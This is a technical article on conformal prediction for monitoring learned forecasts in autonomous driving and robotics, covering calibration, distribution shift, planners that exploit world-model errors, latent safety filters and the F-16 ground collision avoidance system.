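Calibrating separately on wet roads solves this problem and needs only 19 wet drives for a finite bound at δ = 0.05. But darkness, traffic and road type matter too. Ten such yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, and calibrating separately on each would take at least 19,456 drives, even if all were equally common.

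*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) suggests a less demanding adjustment. A second model estimates the size of the forecast error from the observed states. Calibration divides each score by this estimate, and the monitor multiplies C by it to set the allowance. If C is 1.5, an estimate of 0.2 m on an empty road gives an allowance of 0.3 m, and an estimate of 0.8 m in dense traffic gives 1.2 m. The guarantee still holds only on average, so if the second model underestimates errors in the rain, the allowance for wet drives is still too small.

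### One check or many

The theorem of Lindemann and colleagues applies to one forecast, made at a time chosen in advance. In their driving tests, that time was step 273 for one controller and step 190 for the other. A deployed monitor makes a new forecast at every step, and each one adds another chance of a false certificate.

With 20 checks at δ = 0.05, the probability of at least one error is 64% if the errors are independent (1 − 0.95^20), and 5% if they always occur together. Consecutive forecasts share most of their input, so the actual probability is probably between these figures, but the theorem doesn't determine where. The problem is worst when a system waits for a favourable result. For example, a car that waits at a junction until it gets its first certificate acts on the most optimistic of its forecasts.

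The weaker of the two guarantees that Hoxha and colleagues offer applies to a randomly chosen step, so it doesn't determine how failures are spread across runs. With δ = 0.1 and 80 checked steps per run, the bound may fail at eight steps per run on average. That could mean eight steps in every run, or all 80 steps in one run out of ten. Scoring each calibration run by its worst step covers the whole run, but far fewer certificates can then be issued. If the system needs only a few verdicts, fixing four checking times in advance and giving each an error probability of δ/4 often loses fewer certificates.

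### When runs stop being interchangeable

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means the calibration runs and the new run are equally likely to have occurred in any order. Roughly, someone given all the recordings without dates could only guess which was the new one. Independent runs from the same source are exchangeable.

New weather breaks the condition. If rain makes every forecast error in the nineteen-drive example 50% larger, C is still 0.8, the 18th smallest of the original scores, but only 15 of the 19 enlarged scores are at or below it. A change in the mix of familiar road conditions also breaks it. If half of all winter drives are wet instead of a tenth, the coverage in the earlier example falls from 95% to 79%, although the monitor performs as before on each kind of road. Overall coverage is therefore most sensitive to a change of season when it averages over situations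 with very different coverage.

A new controller has a similar effect. Lindemann and colleagues trained separate predictors and computed separate bounds for their two lane-keeping controllers. The bound was smaller for the controller with the barrier function, perhaps because its drives varied less. If they had used that bound for the other controller, the bound would probably have failed in more than 5% of drives. A software update that changes how the car drives therefore requires a new calibration. The monitor's interventions can also change the runs.

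Most published tests cannot detect failures caused by differences between the calibration data and deployment conditions. Hoxha and colleagues drew their calibration and test scenarios at random from the same part of the Waymo dataset, so the two sets were interchangeable by design. Their coverage figures are good evidence that the method works as the theory predicts, but they don't show how it would perform in a city outside the dataset. Hoxha and colleagues refer readers to robust conformal prediction for differences in region or weather.

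### Allowing for a limited shift

Robust conformal prediction allows the distribution of deployment runs to differ from that of calibration runs by at most ε, instead of requiring the two to be the same. Zhao and colleagues allow several measures of difference. The simplest is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If an error bound holds in 95% of runs from the calibration distribution and ε is 0.05, it holds in at least 90% of deployment runs.

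To reach 1 − δ in deployment, the engineer therefore has to aim for 1 − δ + ε in calibration. For total variation, the paper's general formula reduces to a small change in the quantile rule:

p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉

In the nineteen-drive example with δ = 0.1, an assumed shift of 0.05 moves p from 18 to 19 and C from 0.8 to 1.5. The forecast with a robustness of 1.2 then loses its certificate. The effect of larger shifts at δ = 0.1 is:

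| Assumed shift ε | Place of C among 99 sorted scores | Fewest runs for a finite C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90th | 9 |
| 0.02 | 92nd | 12 |
| 0.05 | 95th | 19 |
| 0.09 | 99th | 99 |
| 0.10 or more | none | no number is enough |

The last row follows because the assumption allows a share ε of deployment runs to be unlike anything in the calibration set, with errors of any size. If ε reaches δ, those runs alone can account for the entire permitted error rate. The original indirect method divides δ among the H predicted steps, so it would need ε below δ/H, or 0.00025 for the 200-step F-16 forecast. Using one scaled score per run avoids this restriction.

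The main experiment used a simulated Franka robot arm that carries a 3 cm cube to a target. On the way, it has to bring the cube within 0.9 m of a human inspector and stay below a speed limit while it is that close. In the calibration runs, the cube started at a random point between 0.40 and 0.60 m along each horizontal axis. The deployment runs shifted this range by 1 cm, to between 0.41 and 0.61 m.

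Zhao and colleagues set δ = 0.2, used 1,500 calibration runs and repeated the test 50 times with 200 deployment runs each. They estimated ε = 0.051 for the direct method, which moves C from the 1,201st to the 1,278th smallest score. For the indirect versions they estimated ε = 0.076, and coverage exceeded the 80% target. The paper shows the direct method's coverage only as a histogram. A shift of 0.051 can lower coverage from 80% to about 75% at worst, so the test could not have revealed a large failure. The researchers also excluded every run in which the arm failed to place the cube near the target. A monitor in deployment cannot exclude those runs, because it has to operate before their outcome is known.

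A simpler example in the same paper gives clearer support. The runs were copies of one recorded F-16 flight with random noise added to the altitude. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in deployment. With an estimated ε of 0.142 and a target of 80%, the direct method reached the target only with the correction. The indirect versions reached it without the correction because they were already more conservative than necessary.

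### Where the limit comes from

The correction is only as accurate as the value used for ε, which can't be determined directly from the deployment conditions. One approach is to bound the total variation between the distributions of whole trajectories. In the arm experiment, the old and new starting areas overlap by 95% along each axis, so the total variation between the distributions of starting points is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 (if the excluded runs make no difference). The trajectories differ by at least as much, because each includes its starting point. Moving the cube by slightly more than 2 cm would raise this figure above 0.2, and a bound on trajectories would then permit no certificate at δ = 0.2. In the aircraft example, small differences in noise accumulate over 106 independent altitude values, and the total variation between whole flights is about 0.7.

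The forecast errors may change much less than the trajectories do. Computing a score from a trajectory never increases the total variation and often greatly reduces it, which is why ε is 0.142 instead of 0.7 in the aircraft example. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated ε from the scores. For the arm, they took 800 runs from each setting, fitted a smooth curve to each set of scores and computed the area between the curves.

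Estimating ε requires deployment runs with known outcomes, and an engineer who has 800 such runs can calibrate on them directly without ε. The researchers say that their estimates serve to validate the method and that in practice ε is a tuning parameter, as in robust control. The robust method is more useful when the limit on the shift comes from another source. For example, a manufacturer could measure the shift between its simulator and each of five earlier robots, then use the largest value as ε for the sixth. It would have to assume that the sixth robot's shift is no larger than that value.

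Later results show that ε would be hard to guess from the size of a physical change. In the 2025 drone simulations, Zhao and colleagues lowered the swarm's reference speed from 6 to 5.9, less than 2%. The estimated ε for a requirement on a single drone was 0.172, most of the available δ of 0.2. For a requirement that included communication within the swarm, the same change gave 0.140 with five drones, 0.077 with seven and 0.145 with ten. Their comparison of three kinds of predictor used δ = 0.3, and the largest estimate was 0.217, which would have ruled out a finite bound at δ = 0.2.

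Some observations can show that an assumed limit is too small, even without data on outcomes. If it rained in 10% of calibration drives and it rains in 30% of deployment drives, the two sources differ by at least 0.2, so any limit below 0.2 is too small. No such comparison can confirm that a limit is large enough, because the sources may also differ in ways that nobody has measured or that have not yet appeared. A hazard that is new in deployment and affects 1% of drives has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 100 drives.

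### Adjusting the allowance after each error

Adaptive conformal methods need no limit on the shift. They monitor how often the bound fails and change it accordingly. The usual rule keeps a working error probability δ(t), which determines C at time t, and updates it after each outcome:

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + γ × (δ − miss(t))

miss(t) is 1 if the forecast error exceeded C and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With δ = 0.05, γ = 0.02 and a starting value of 0.05, one miss lowers the working value to 0.031, which enlarges C. Each success raises it by 0.001, so 19 successes undo one miss. Three misses in a row from the starting value bring it below zero. C is then infinite, and the monitor certifies nothing until seven successes have brought the value back to zero.

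Adding up the updates over T forecasts gives the guarantee. The working value can never fall below −γ, since no miss is possible while C is infinite, so the share of misses is at most

δ + (δ(1) + γ)/(γT)

With the values above, that is 8.5% after 100 forecasts and 5.35% after 1,000. The result holds for any sequence of runs, even if the conditions change every day.

The guarantee also concerns only the long-run frequency of errors, so it is poorly suited to rare and irreversible failures. The rule adjusts only after a miss, and when a requirement has a long horizon, the outcome is known only many steps after the forecast. Quiet periods can also leave the allowance C too small. On an empty motorway, nearly every forecast succeeds, so the working value rises and C shrinks until about 5% of these easy forecasts miss. If the traffic ahead then stops suddenly, C is still sized for the empty road.

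A prediction can miss without causing an accident, which partly answers this objection. If the model predicts a gap of 30 m and the actual gap is 27 m, the rule adjusts to the error without a collision. This helps when forecasts deteriorate gradually, as on a road that slowly gets wetter. It doesn't help with sudden braking if errors in ordinary traffic don't help predict errors in an emergency. Hoxha and colleagues cite 2023 work by Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues that applies adaptive conformal prediction to motion planning among moving agents, and they name adaptive methods as a possible extension of their own monitor.

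### Forecasts that could not happen

The monitor can also check whether a forecast is physically possible before testing any formula on it. If a forecast shows a car gaining 10 m/s in a tenth of a second, the car's acceleration is 100 m/s², about ten times that of gravity, and the monitor can reject the forecast. Few wrong forecasts are so obviously impossible. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Barak Or, 2026) studies checks for the harder case in which the monitor has no physical model and sees only a proposed sequence of states and commands.

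The data were recordings of PushT, a robot pushing task. Each sample covered 3.2 seconds and contained 33 positions of the pusher and 32 commands, each a target position for the pusher. Five neural networks learned to predict the next position from the current position and command. A sequence's score was the largest difference between any of its positions and the networks' average one-step prediction. The faulty sequences were recorded ones altered in six ways, for example by rotating part of a path or reversing the order of several commands.

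The comparison used 700 unaltered and 5,250 altered samples. It measured the probability that a random altered sample scores higher than a random unaltered one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A score based on disagreement with the learned model reached 0.982, while one based only on how abruptly the positions change reached 0.592. Two of the six alterations leave the positions untouched, so the position-based score can do no better than guessing on them, but it still averages only about 0.64 on the other four. Adding other checks to the model-based score and taking the largest value lowered the result slightly, to 0.957.

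The high figure is partly due to the design of the test. Each alteration changed either the positions or the commands and left the other as recorded, which produces the mismatch that the best-performing score measures. The labels record whether someone altered a sample, not whether the motion is physically possible. The paper does not claim to guarantee feasibility, warns that the absence of an alarm does not certify safety, and does not report how often the calibrated threshold raises false alarms on new data.

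A monitor that forecasts has a further limitation. If the same one-step model produces the forecast and checks it, the disagreement is always zero, however wrong the forecast is. An alternative, described in Or, is to predict four steps directly and compare the result with a two-step forecast extended by another two steps. If the results differ, at least one of them is wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree, since a model that always predicts an unchanged gap will always agree with itself. The experiments did not include this check.

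Such checks may be more useful for detecting distribution shift than for establishing feasibility. The threshold in the PushT study is at about the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, so about 5% of similar samples should exceed it. If 20% exceeded it in deployment, the calibration and deployment distributions would differ by about 0.15, and the engineer would know before any run failed that an assumed ε of 0.05 was too small for whole runs.

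### The case for a conditional guarantee

Defenders of conformal monitoring can accept most of these objections. Their main reply is that the alternative is usually a forecast with no stated error. Other methods must also make assumptions about deployment. Reachable sets, for instance, depend on a bound on the model's error, which engineers usually estimate from recordings.

The guarantee is also specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike a vague assurance that the model is accurate. If a bound with δ = 0.05 fails in 12 of the first 100 deployment drives, an engineer can conclude that something has changed, because a valid bound from a large calibration set would have only about a 0.4% chance of failing that often.

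This reply is strong for the average over all drives but weaker for the dangerous ones. If 4% of drives violate the formula, a sample of 100 contains about four dangerous drives. Even if the monitor withholds a certificate from all four, the true share of dangerous drives that it certifies could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 5% would require observing 59 dangerous drives with no false certificates, which means nearly 1,500 drives in total.

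## What happens when a predicted verdict decides the action

A monitor that only records its verdicts doesn't affect the car, but engineers usually check forecasts in order to act on them. A planner discards manoeuvres that fail the check, or a safety system overrides the controller. Both uses can undermine a guarantee that was valid when the monitor only recorded verdicts. A planner tends to pick plans for which the model's predictions are too optimistic, and an override produces a run that would not otherwise have happened.

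### Searching among unsafe plans

Suppose that every available way of overtaking a lorry breaks the distance requirement, and that each has a 5% chance of being wrongly predicted safe by the model. If a planner tries 100 of them and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one is predicted safe is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The planner discards the plans predicted to be unsafe, so any plan it keeps is one that the model got wrong.

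Subtracting an allowance for forecast error delays this effect but does not prevent it. Suppose that every plan misses the requirement by 0.5 m and that errors in predicted robustness are normally distributed around zero. Suppose also that one in twenty predictions is too optimistic by more than 0.5 m. Calibration on single plans at δ = 0.05 then gives an allowance of 0.5 m.

| Plans tried | Chance that one looks safe, no allowance | Chance that one looks safe, 0.5 m allowance | Average predicted robustness of the best plan (m) |
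|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05% | −0.50 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | −0.03 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 39% | 0.49 |
| 9,000 | almost 100% | 99% | 0.66 |

The last column shows that a longer search makes the best plan look safer, although all the plans are equally unsafe.

In practice, similar plans share most of their errors, so the errors are not independent. If the 100 plans fell into ten groups that pass or fail together, the chance of a false pass without an allowance would be 40%. But planners don't draw plans at random. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that an optimiser keeps concentrating on action sequences where the learned model's error is favourable.

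An engineer can include the search in the calibration. For each calibration run, the planner searches as usual, the robot executes the chosen plan, and the engineer scores that plan as in the direct method. The ranking argument then applies to the planner and the model together, as long as both of them and the length of the search stay the same. The robot may execute unsafe plans during these runs, so the calibration usually has to take place in a simulator.

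### When a longer search makes plans worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the selection effect on published world models. They mainly used a planner called the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcome, and samples new sequences similar to those. It runs for 30 rounds, evaluating 9,000 candidates per problem. After every round, they executed the current plan from the same starting state.

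In one task, an agent has to pass through a door in a wall to reach a goal. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking. The final plan failed on 64 of the 122 problems that some earlier plan had solved. In every possible comparison between a successful earlier plan and the failing final one, the model gave the failing plan the better score.

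The effect varied widely across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. The final plan failed on 0% to 68% of the problems solved earlier, and on 8% or less in six combinations. Small losses are weak evidence of the effect, because a planner whose plans fluctuate between rounds would also lose some problems that it had solved in one of 30 rounds. The fall from 56% to 39% is harder to explain by fluctuation. However, the training data for that task contained position labels that disagreed with the images, and the failing plans exploited this fault. A model retrained on corrected labels reached 82%.

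On the door task, the world model's predicted distance from the goal ranked a successful plan above a failed one only 51% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Tian and colleagues therefore trained a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. This raised the final success rate from 39% to 76% without changing the world model.

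Retraining on the planner's own failures also helps. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted a cube would attach to a robot arm whose grasp had missed. After retraining on such failures, success on the harder tasks rose from 83.4% to 88.6% for one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% for another. The paper does not establish when the problem will recur.

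A stronger optimiser does not necessarily exploit the model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners that follow gradients with planners that sample. All of them overestimated their reward over a 10-step horizon by similar amounts, from 2.05 to 2.19 points. The paper attributes this to how its value estimate was trained, but the comparison includes no plans chosen without a search, so it cannot show how much of the overestimate comes from selection.

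### How interventions change the runs

Suppose an engineer calibrates a monitor on drives in which it had no control, then lets it brake whenever a forecast fails the safety requirement. Until the first override, each drive is the same as it would have been without the monitor, so a bound calibrated on whole drives still applies. After the override, the car is braking harder than in most of the calibration drives and nearby drivers are reacting to that, so the calibration scores may not include any from comparable conditions.

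In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) present a monitor that overrides a robot's controller. Its guarantee requires deployment runs to be interchangeable with calibration runs, and they note that overrides can break this condition if the calibration set contains no recovery actions.

Recalibrating on drives with the monitor in control doesn't simply solve the problem, because each new error bound changes the car's behaviour, which makes the bound out of date again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. A planner needs an error bound to choose its behaviour, but that behaviour affects how people move, and so affects the errors. For example, a car that keeps 1 m from pedestrians may startle them into moving less predictably than they did in the data used to calculate the 1 m.

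To correct for this, the paper adds a margin to the error bound before each update. If q is the bound measured under the current behaviour, the next planner uses q + M, where M covers the largest change in the errors that the new behaviour could cause. As in robust conformal prediction, the guarantee depends on a limit that someone has to justify, in this case a limit on how strongly people react to the car.

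Recalibration can also make a successful monitor less cautious. If the monitor brakes whenever the leader does, the actual gap on those drives stays larger than it would have been, so the forecasts look less optimistic than they were. Calibrating on these drives gives a smaller allowance, so the monitor intervenes less often and some of the dangerous cases return.

It is also hard to tell whether an override was necessary. When the car brakes and nothing happens, the recording doesn't show whether it would otherwise have come too close. Engineers can replay the same situation without the override in a simulator but not on a road, so they have to estimate the number of false alarms on the road.

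### A robot arm and a forbidden cell

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that discards plans because of predicted violations. A simulated arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a three-by-three grid of 13.3 cm cells. The cube has to reach the cell opposite its starting cell, and the centre cell is forbidden. Each planner made 400 runs, covering 50 variations of each of eight pairs of start and goal cells.

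The planner builds a tree of possible pushes, up to three deep. For each push, a world model predicts the next latent state from the camera image, and a small network called a probe reads the cube's position from that state. If the predicted position breaks a rule, the planner prunes that branch. The arm carries out the first push of the best remaining plan, and the planner starts again from a new image.

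The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, a language for obligations, permissions and exceptions, instead of signal temporal logic. A coloured sign can change what is allowed. When it is yellow, the arm must first push the cube to a check-in cell. If the cube has avoided the centre until then, the sign turns green and the centre is permitted; otherwise, the sign turns red and the arm must stop. Another rule sets a repair duty: a cube in the forbidden cell must move to the nearest permitted one.

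The planner that pruned violations complied in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as a planner that ignored the rules. The pruning planner complied in 93% of runs when it used the simulator's true positions. Waldner and colleagues attribute the 28.3-percentage-point difference to learned perception, but the difference also includes forecast error, because the true positions replaced both the world model's predictions and the probe's readings.

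Enforcing the rules reduced how often the planner reached the goal. The planner that ignored the rules reached the goal in 99.8% of runs, but the pruning planner did so in only 66.2%, mainly because a violation led to a red sign and a halt. A third planner could break a rule if this brought the cube more than 6.7 cm closer to its goal per violation. It reached the goal in 95.8% of runs but kept out of the forbidden cell in fewer than half.

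The position errors, measured after each executed push and pooled over the three planners, were:

| | Error (m) | Share of a cell's width |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.019 | 14% |
| Mean | 0.031 | 23% |
| 90th percentile | 0.067 | 50% |
| 99th percentile | 0.190 | 143% |

Such errors matter because the cube nearly fills a cell. When it is centred in a cell next to the forbidden one, its edge is only (0.133 − 0.09)/2 = 0.0215 m from the boundary, so an average error towards the forbidden cell is enough to move the edge across.

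Keeping the cube's predicted outline at least 0.04 m from the forbidden cell raised compliance to 88.7%, and more runs reached the goal. The margin recovered most of the loss due to prediction error. However, a cell is only 0.043 m wider than the cube, so a margin above that leaves no permitted position beside the forbidden cell if the whole cube must also stay on the grid. The 99th percentile of prediction error, 0.190 m, is therefore too large for any workable margin to cover. Waldner and colleagues suggest conformal prediction for these large errors, but on this grid a bound that covered them would rule out every route past the centre.

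The errors were measured only on pushes that a planner had chosen. Comparing them with errors on random pushes would show how much of the error came from the planner's search.

False alarms also required the arm to correct violations that had not occurred. The repair duty was in force 129 times for the pruning planner, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the forbidden cell. These errors came from misreading the cube's current position, so a better forecast would not have prevented them.

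The planner did respond correctly to changes in the rules. When it could move the cube into the centre, it did so in 7.4% of decisions while the centre was forbidden and in 53.5% while it was permitted. In a separate test, the researchers added a rule during the run and withdrew permission to use the centre. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 114 of these it was back in a permitted cell by the next step. Checking the rules took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per push.

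### Four readings of one rule

"The cube must not be in the centre cell" can refer to the cube's midpoint or to its whole footprint. It can also apply throughout each push or only when the cube is at rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under all four readings. The table gives the percentage of runs that obeyed this one rule:

| Planner | Midpoint, full path | Footprint, full path | Midpoint, at rest | Footprint, at rest |
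|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rules | 13.8 | 11.3 | 35.2 | 13.0 |
| Accepts violations at a price | 55.7 | 44.8 | 68.0 | 49.7 |
| Prunes violations | 94.8 | 65.5 | 97.8 | 83.3 |

For the pruning planner, changing from the midpoint to the footprint lowers the full-path score from 94.8% to 65.5%. This 29.3-point drop is slightly larger than the difference in score between predicted and true positions.

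The footprint reading adds a safety margin to the midpoint reading by requiring the midpoint to stay half a cube's width, or 0.045 m, outside the cell. The pruning planner enforced the footprint reading, so its 94.8% measures how well a planner meets the more lenient midpoint reading when it aims for the stricter one. A planner that enforced only the midpoint reading would probably push the cube closer to the cell and score lower on both readings.

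In 17.8% of its runs, the pruning planner broke the footprint rule only while the cube was moving. A monitor that checked only the images before and after each push would have missed these violations.

### Filters that override the controller

Pruning a planner's plans requires access to its search, but a safety filter can be added to any controller, including a human operator, because it checks only the next action and replaces it if necessary. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter for failures that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to describe with physical quantities, such as spilling sweets from an open bag.

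The filter has to act before the failure is visible. Once the robot has jerked the bag upwards, the sweets may spill whatever it does next. A classifier first learns a margin ℓ(z) that is negative when the latent state z shows a failure. A second network then learns a value function V, which is the worst margin still to come if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on:

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), highest V(z′) over all actions )

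Here z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts for an action. The minimum makes V negative if a failure is already present, or if failure is unavoidable because every available action leads to a state with negative V.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the safest action is to brake fully, so V is the smallest future gap under full braking, minus 2 m. This equals gap − 2 − v²/(2a), the braking-distance predicate. The latent filter learns such a function when nobody can write one down. V is the robustness of "always safe" under the best possible behaviour.

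At run time, the world model predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a backup controller trained to choose the action with the highest V takes over. In practice, the researchers use a version of the equation that gives less weight to later events, and train both networks by trial and error inside the world model. Training there avoids causing more real failures, but the training data must already contain some. For the sweets, 150 of the 1,300 recorded runs ended in spills.

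Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car whose exact safe region they could compute. Using images, the filter classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a filter that received the true state. It misclassified about 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe. The backup controller avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where a perfect controller could have done so.

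In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced violations from 36% to 20% and raised successful lifts from 64% to 80%. Another filter, which predicts the risk of failure, had a 22% violation rate at its stricter setting but left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

On a real arm, a controller trained on dangerous ways of lifting the bag spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The samples are small, so four spills in 15 runs would still be compatible with a true spill rate as high as 55%. The filter did not hinder a careful controller, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but failed on two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer.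 The researchers claim no formal guarantee, since the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

The original filter also has to be retrained for each new constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) instead trains one filter on many possible constraints. The user then supplies an image of the situation to avoid, and latent states count as failures if their similarity to that image exceeds a calibrated threshold.

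### When the filter relies on a wrong prediction

Searching for the highest V during training creates another selection effect. If the world model wrongly predicts that one action escapes a failure, the maximum selects that action, and V becomes too high for every state that leads there. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on data that did not include a car entering a certain dangerous area. When the model had to predict this, it predicted that the car would jump instantly to a safe place.

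The UNISafe filter trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure, so the backup controller avoids unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. Conformal prediction sets the disagreement threshold using only familiar runs. This limits how often the filter mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones, but does not bound how many unfamiliar ones the filter misses.

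Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal tested this with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast as expected in a slippery area. The networks' disagreement stayed low, UNISafe did not react in time, and the car crashed. Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next image. As this error grows, the filter searches a larger region around the next prediction and uses the lowest V it finds there. An adaptive conformal rule sets the size of the region, up to a fixed maximum.

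The hardware test consisted of 480 runs in which a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The new filter rescued many throws that would otherwise have missed, even when the world model received outdated images. With outdated images, the best competing filter rescued half as many. Each check took 40 milliseconds, about twice as long as the other filters' checks but fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

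The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. For ten-second runs with the hardware settings, it ensures only that in at least 75% of runs, the prediction error exceeds the search region at no more than 56% of steps. It does not bound the number of failures. Like other adaptive methods, the filter reacts only after an error.

### How many safe actions a filter refuses

A filter could avoid all failures by refusing every action. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compared filters calibrated to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions. A simulated ball had to roll through a maze without touching the walls or a block whose position changed between runs. Each filter used the planner's own latent state, one trained jointly on prediction and safety, or one from a separate network trained only on safety.

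| Filter based on | Safe actions refused (%) | Dangerous actions due to the block accepted (%) | Goals reached (%) | Runs ending in wall contact (%) | Runs ending in block contact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72 | 37 | 11 |
| Planner's latent state | 30.2 | 15.3 | 39 | 1 | 3 |
| Jointly trained latent state | 31.8 | 11.6 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate safety network | 16.1 | 2.9 | 72 | 6 | 1 |

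All three filters accepted about 2% of dangerous actions overall. The block was visible in the images, but the planner's latent state contained almost no information about it. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter based on that latent state always made the same decision for both scenes. It still met the 2% target because most dangers came from the walls.

With the separate safety network, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, with far fewer wall contacts. Its wall-contact rate of 6% was higher than with the other filters, but those filters often stopped the ball, which also prevents contacts. The planner's actions may also have been harder to judge than the random calibration actions. Mootz and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the bound to actions that a planner proposes.

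### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used an automatic override based on predictions since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents pilots from flying an undamaged F-16 into the ground, for example after they lose consciousness in a tight turn. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Auto GCAS uses a model that engineers built by hand, whereas the simulated F-16 study used a trained network to forecast the altitude.

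Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that uses precise navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain. AFRL adds that the position comes from GPS and that the system scans the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected position. If the system predicts an imminent collision, at the last instant it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

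To wait that long, the system needs an accurate estimate of how much height the aircraft will lose in a recovery. A hand-built model can provide one because speed, angle and turning force determine most of the result, and engineers can check it in flight tests. In a simplified calculation, an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s loses roughly 210 m while a 5g pull brings it level. If it has to roll its wings level before the pull, it loses another 125 m for each second that takes.

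The designers put particular weight on avoiding unnecessary activations. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains why preventing nuisance warnings ranks above recovering the aircraft. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, also lists a requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, engineers adjusted the trajectory predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers after 2010 to widen protection and reduce nuisance activations.

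AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both pages are undated, so one count may be older. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of the pilots saved, a trainee who lost consciousness under high g-forces. In such a case, the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed without the override.

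None of these accounts gives the number of false activations or of crashes the system failed to prevent. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, but the saves alone cannot confirm that figure. The rate of false activations would be hard to establish even with complete flight records, because a conscious pilot might have pulled up a moment later anyway.

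Auto GCAS largely avoids the two problems that affect learned planners and filters. It uses one fixed recovery manoeuvre instead of searching thousands of plans for one that passes its check. Its intervention changes the flight, but engineers have modelled and tested the manoeuvre, and the ground does not react to it. A car braking in traffic lacks both advantages if its planner searches for plans that pass the check and nearby drivers react to the braking.
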